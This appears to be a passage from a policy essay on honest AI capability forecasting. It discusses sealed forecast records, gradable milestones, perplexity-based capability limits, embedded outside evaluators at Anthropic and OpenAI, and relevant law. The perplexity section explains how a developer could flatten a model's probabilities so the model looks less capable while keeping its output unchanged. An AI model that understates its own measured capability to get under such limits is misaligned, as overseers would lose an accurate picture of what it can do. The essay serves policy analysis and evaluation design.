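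The easiest remedy is for a company to record the forecast made for its decision-makers before anyone drafts a public text. In the launch example, the AI system would answer the board's question in a conversation that doesn't mention investors, and the company would save the answer, 0.30, with its date. If the letter to investors then gives 0.40, its writer has to explain the difference in writing. A good explanation would be that a second supplier signed on Tuesday. It would be worse to explain that the letter counts a limited release as a launch, but an auditor could at least see where the extra 0.10 came from.

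The record makes shading much easier to detect. Investors would need the outcomes of 84 launches to find an exaggeration of 0.10, while an auditor with the record only has to compare two numbers. The study of Japanese companies' confidential forecasts made the same kind of comparison and found a bias that would not have shown up in the companies' average errors.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report about its models and gave METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems, a fuller private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated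 from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so this wasn't shading in the strict sense. But it left out the uncertainty, and a reader could easily have thought the company was comfortably below two. Nobody outside the company would have known about the difference if METR hadn't read both versions.

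A private record fails if people write it with a later reader in mind. The finance director became vaguer with her board when her forecast might leak before the fund invested, and an executive who expects a lawsuit may be vague too. The company should keep the record sealed until the outside audience has made its decision.

A company that keeps a forecast private at first can still prove when it made the forecast. On that day, it publishes a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file containing the forecast. When the company later releases the file, anyone can repeat the computation and check that the string matches. The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could discover the forecast early by computing the hash for every percentage from 0 to 100. A dishonest company could publish hashes for forecasts of 20, 30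 and 40 per cent and later release only the file that suits it, so the rule has to allow only one file per question and require the company to release every file.

### Making a vague forecast gradable

Suppose a developer announces in December 2026 that it expects "transformative systems within two years". No outcome could clearly prove it wrong. A gradable version might read:

> We see a 35 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2028, an AI system will complete at least half of 100 software-engineering tasks with no human help after the initial instructions. An outside evaluator will draw the tasks at random from work that engineers at three AI companies finished during 2028, and that took an experienced engineer one to three months each. The evaluator will grade the results against the tests that the engineers' own work had to pass, and publish the grades by 31 March 2029. Each developer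 may enter one system, once. We also see a 60 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2027, a system will pass the same kind of test on tasks that took one to two weeks. If this happens, we will raise the first forecast to 55 per cent, and if it doesn't, we will lower it to 5 per cent.

This forecast is hypothetical, but its numbers are consistent, since 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.35. If a developer publishes all four numbers and then misses the milestone in 2027, it can't leave its forecast unchanged without contradicting what it published.

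The random draw matters because researchers who choose their own tasks will probably pick ones AI can do. The limit on entries matters because a system can pass a 100-task test by luck. A system with a true success rate of 45 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance of passing, and if five such systems took separate tests, the chance that at least one would pass is about 64 per cent. With 400 tasks, a single system's chance falls to between 2 and 3 per cent.

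Milestones are more useful for comparing forecasters when they disagree about how likely those milestones are. Redwood Research wanted Anthropic to name early events that the company expected and its critics didn't, so that both could learn something before 2027. If a developer gives the 2027 milestone a 60 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 15 per cent, meeting it favours the developer's forecast by 4 to 1, and missing it favours the sceptic's by about 2 to 1. If both give it 90 per cent, the result doesn't show who is the better forecaster.

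Milestones also give outsiders more forecasts to grade, but related milestones add less information than independent ones. If a developer that makes three dated projections a year attached four independent milestones to each, outsiders could detect an exaggeration of 0.10 in seven years instead of 28. But milestones on the same path tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, outsiders would need 210 milestones, which would take 17½ years.

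Resolution criteria make a forecast verifiable later and make shading somewhat easier to detect, but they don't change the motive for shading. A developer can pick a test that its unreleased models have already passed. The strongest systems may also stay inside the company, and then outsiders can't grade the forecast on time unless the evaluator has access to those systems. "Transformative" also suggests a change in the economy, which no coding test measures. A system could pass the test in 2028 while most businesses hardly used it.

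### Choosing the yardstick

A dispute in late 2026 shows how much a developer's choice of measure matters. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

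Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next word. If the words that really come next had probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, which is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is a single number that anyone with the model and the text can compute. Its logarithm is the average penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper, so a developer can't expect to improve a model's perplexity by having it misstate its probabilities.

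If there is a limit on how capable a model may be, however, a developer may want its model to look worse. Suppose a model gives each correct word a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. The developer could halve all the model's probabilities and spread the remaining probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The perplexity would rise to almost 8, but the model would still rank the words in the same order, so always picking the top word would produce the same text.

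Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more powerful.

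Kaplan works for a competitor, but outsiders can check his argument without trusting him. Even if he is right, the perplexity figures are useful because they let outsiders compare a developer's models over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called OpenAI's release of its own figures an excellent sign.

Using many benchmarks avoids some of these problems but still leaves many choices about how to calculate the result. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's combined benchmark score had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. A developer that picks its assumptions after seeing the results could therefore report almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling of the rate. Developers should fix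 both the measure and the method of calculation when they make the forecast.

### Letting someone else grade

OpenAI itself judged that it had met its research-intern goal. An independent grader has less reason to be generous and can also judge whether a developer's argument supports its conclusion, which can't be determined from outcomes.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the Opus 4.6 model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff and give them more precise answers to choose from.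 Someone who checked only whether a catastrophe had happened would have judged the forecast correct and missed the gaps in the report's evidence.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was similarly mixed on the August edition. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

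Payment can weaken a grader's independence. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the principle that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. Accenture has many other clients and may not depend on Anthropic, but its evaluators still have a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

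Letting a developer choose its own evaluator can bias the forecast even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would each estimate a model's chance of causing serious harm, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A developer that knows their views and hires the most favourable one will get an estimate about 2.3 points too low on average. The problem was worse with the brokerage analysts who relied on companies for information and business, because they also had a reason to be favourable.

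The audience can also get better at judging forecasts. In their experiments with partly checkable claims, Mahmud and colleagues turned the best results from earlier rounds into written advice for the AI systems judging the claims. The advice made those systems harder to mislead. A regulator could prepare similar advice from developers' past forecasts, although it would have far fewer examples to learn from.

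### What outside evaluators may publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic started in October by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

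OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. The table compares METR's terms for its autumn assessment of Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements that have the most detailed published terms.

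| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 12 August to 29 October | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | It may request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information |
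| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How removals affect its conclusions, and which questions it couldn't assess | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |
| Other limits | Anthropic could refuse requests for information | It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

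In each agreement, the evaluator controls the conclusions and the company controls much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Some were hard even to describe without revealing what was removed.

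Readers learned that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. That is more informative than "not yet by a factor of 2". But readers can't examine the team's reasons, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

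Unravelling requires readers to assume the worst about withheld evidence, but they can't safely do so because a developer may be withholding it to protect trade secrets. Giving evaluators the right to explain which removals mattered restores some of the pressure to disclose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

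OpenAI's rule about staff conversations goes further than a limit on documents. If an engineer told Apollo Research that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could publish this only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence, such as the system's logs. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so refusing has some downside for OpenAI.

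The Transluce agreement has the most serious gap for forecasting because Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about unreleased models, which are the best evidence of what a developer will sell next. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the full report will go to the decision-maker, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will get only part of the forecast, though at least the same independent author writes both versions. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

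The published terms for the other two OpenAI assessors are less detailed. METR can set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will publish some findings but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system staff use to talk to each other. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with an employee who contacts it but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects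 to deepen the relationships over time.

Companies can also influence when findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for assessors in September included time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible when a finding would help hackers, but a delay can also move bad news past a product launch or a share sale. A fixed schedule can partly solve this problem. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated at intervals whether or not a developer is releasing a model, which leaves companies less room to choose a flattering moment. The companies still approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

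Outside evaluators mostly make the evidence behind a forecast easier to verify. They can confirm how fast a developer's models have been improving, but not that the improvement will continue until 2028. So far METR has agreed that the risks it reviewed were low, so the arrangement hasn't been tested on a finding of high risk. A company will be under far more pressure to restrict an evaluator who is about to report one.

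### What the law covers

American law gives companies more protection for forecasts than for statements of fact. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for "forward-looking statements", which include projections of revenue and management's plans for products. Shareholders can't win a private lawsuit over such a statement if the company labelled it as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker had "actual knowledge" that the statement was false or misleading.

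The Act joins these two defences with "or", and several federal appeals courts have concluded that adequate warnings protect a company whatever its managers believed. A company that believes a figure is 0.30 but publishes 0.40 may escape liability to shareholders if it describes the risks well. The safe harbour reduces the penalty for shading forecasts so that companies will be willing to publish them at all.

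It doesn't cover claims about what a product can already do, and it doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from bringing its own case. It applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so it doesn't protect a private developer's projections to its backers. It also excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering", so it doesn't protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus.

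Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't untrue just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it reached the opinion. So when Anthropic writes "We believe" before a forecast that AI will transform every sector, a court would ask whether the company really believed the forecast and had the kind of basis investors would expect.

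#### False claims about AI

Regulators and prosecutors have already acted against companies they accused of exaggerating what their AI does. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when testing had found it 53 per cent accurate on general text. The same year, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when people in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing it.

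These cases concern what a product could do when the company made the claim, and investigators could check that. A claim about 2028 is much harder to prosecute, because being wrong isn't fraud. The regulator would have to prove that the company didn't believe its forecast or had no reasonable basis for it, and the best evidence would be a private forecast from the same week. A rule requiring developers to keep such records would therefore strengthen existing laws.

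#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids a developer of the most powerful AI models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and these larger developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

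The ban applies to exaggerated danger as well as to false reassurance. But it excludes statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The ban doesn't cover a false forecast that AGI will arrive by 2028, or that AI will eliminate no jobs, unless the forecast also misleads people about a danger of this kind.

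The penalty is small for a company that is raising billions. If the attorney general catches half of all false statements, a $1 million fine for each one caught deters only statements that would gain the company up to $500,000. Bad publicity and the risk of later lawsuits probably matter more.

Other parts of SB 53 may do more to expose shading. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Like the Japanese government's survey, this gives developers a confidential audience besides the public, and an investigator could compare the summary with the company's public statements. If a developer removes something from a document the law requires it to publish, it must describe and justify the removal as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

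### Would stricter rules bring silence?

A common objection to stricter rules is that companies will forecast less, or will publish only warnings too general to commit them to anything. Companies that stopped giving earnings guidance provide some evidence about the first possibility.

*To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2010) found that American companies that stopped giving quarterly guidance did so mainly because their profits had fallen or they had been missing analysts' forecasts. Afterwards, analysts disagreed more, their forecasts became less accurate, and fewer of them followed the companies. The companies didn't invest more for the long term, which is the benefit opponents of guidance had hoped for.

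Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2011), in *Is Silence Golden?*, also found that companies that stopped giving guidance had been performing poorly, and that analysts' forecasts then became less accurate. Share prices fell on average in the three days around an announcement that guidance would end. But their results were milder in other ways, with no drop in the number of analysts and no increase in share-price volatility. Some of the companies that announced a stop had many long-term investors, who may have had little use for quarterly forecasts.

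When a company stops giving earnings guidance, investors tend to treat it as bad news. This does the company real but limited harm, and it discourages companies with good prospects from going quiet. The comparison with AI is imperfect because analysts can still forecast a company's profits from its published accounts, while outsiders have much less to work with if a developer stops forecasting what its models will do.

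These companies also stopped by choice rather than because of a new rule. The safe harbour in the 1995 Act is a better test of the law's effect, although it loosened the rules. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies issued more forecasts after the Act, and that the increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of lawsuits. The booming market of the late 1990s may explain part of the increase, but it doesn't easily explain the link with lawsuit risk. Stricter liability could plausibly lead companies to issue fewer forecasts.

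The risk that a rule will encourage boilerplate depends on what it punishes. If it punishes forecasts that turn out wrong, a developer that honestly gives an event a 35 per cent chance risks trouble whether or not the event happens, while one that promises "transformative systems" risks nothing. A rule that punishes only omissions encourages long lists of dangers like the one in Anthropic's prospectus. A rule against publishing a forecast that differs, without explanation, from the developer's private one would be less likely to encourage boilerplate, because the developer could comply by copying its own number.

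Such a rule still wouldn't force a silent developer to speak. Officials have more influence when a developer wants something from them. When a developer submits a forecast alongside policy requests, as Anthropic did to the White House in 2025, officials can ask for a probability, resolution criteria and a milestone within the year. If the developer won't provide them, officials can give the forecast date less weight.
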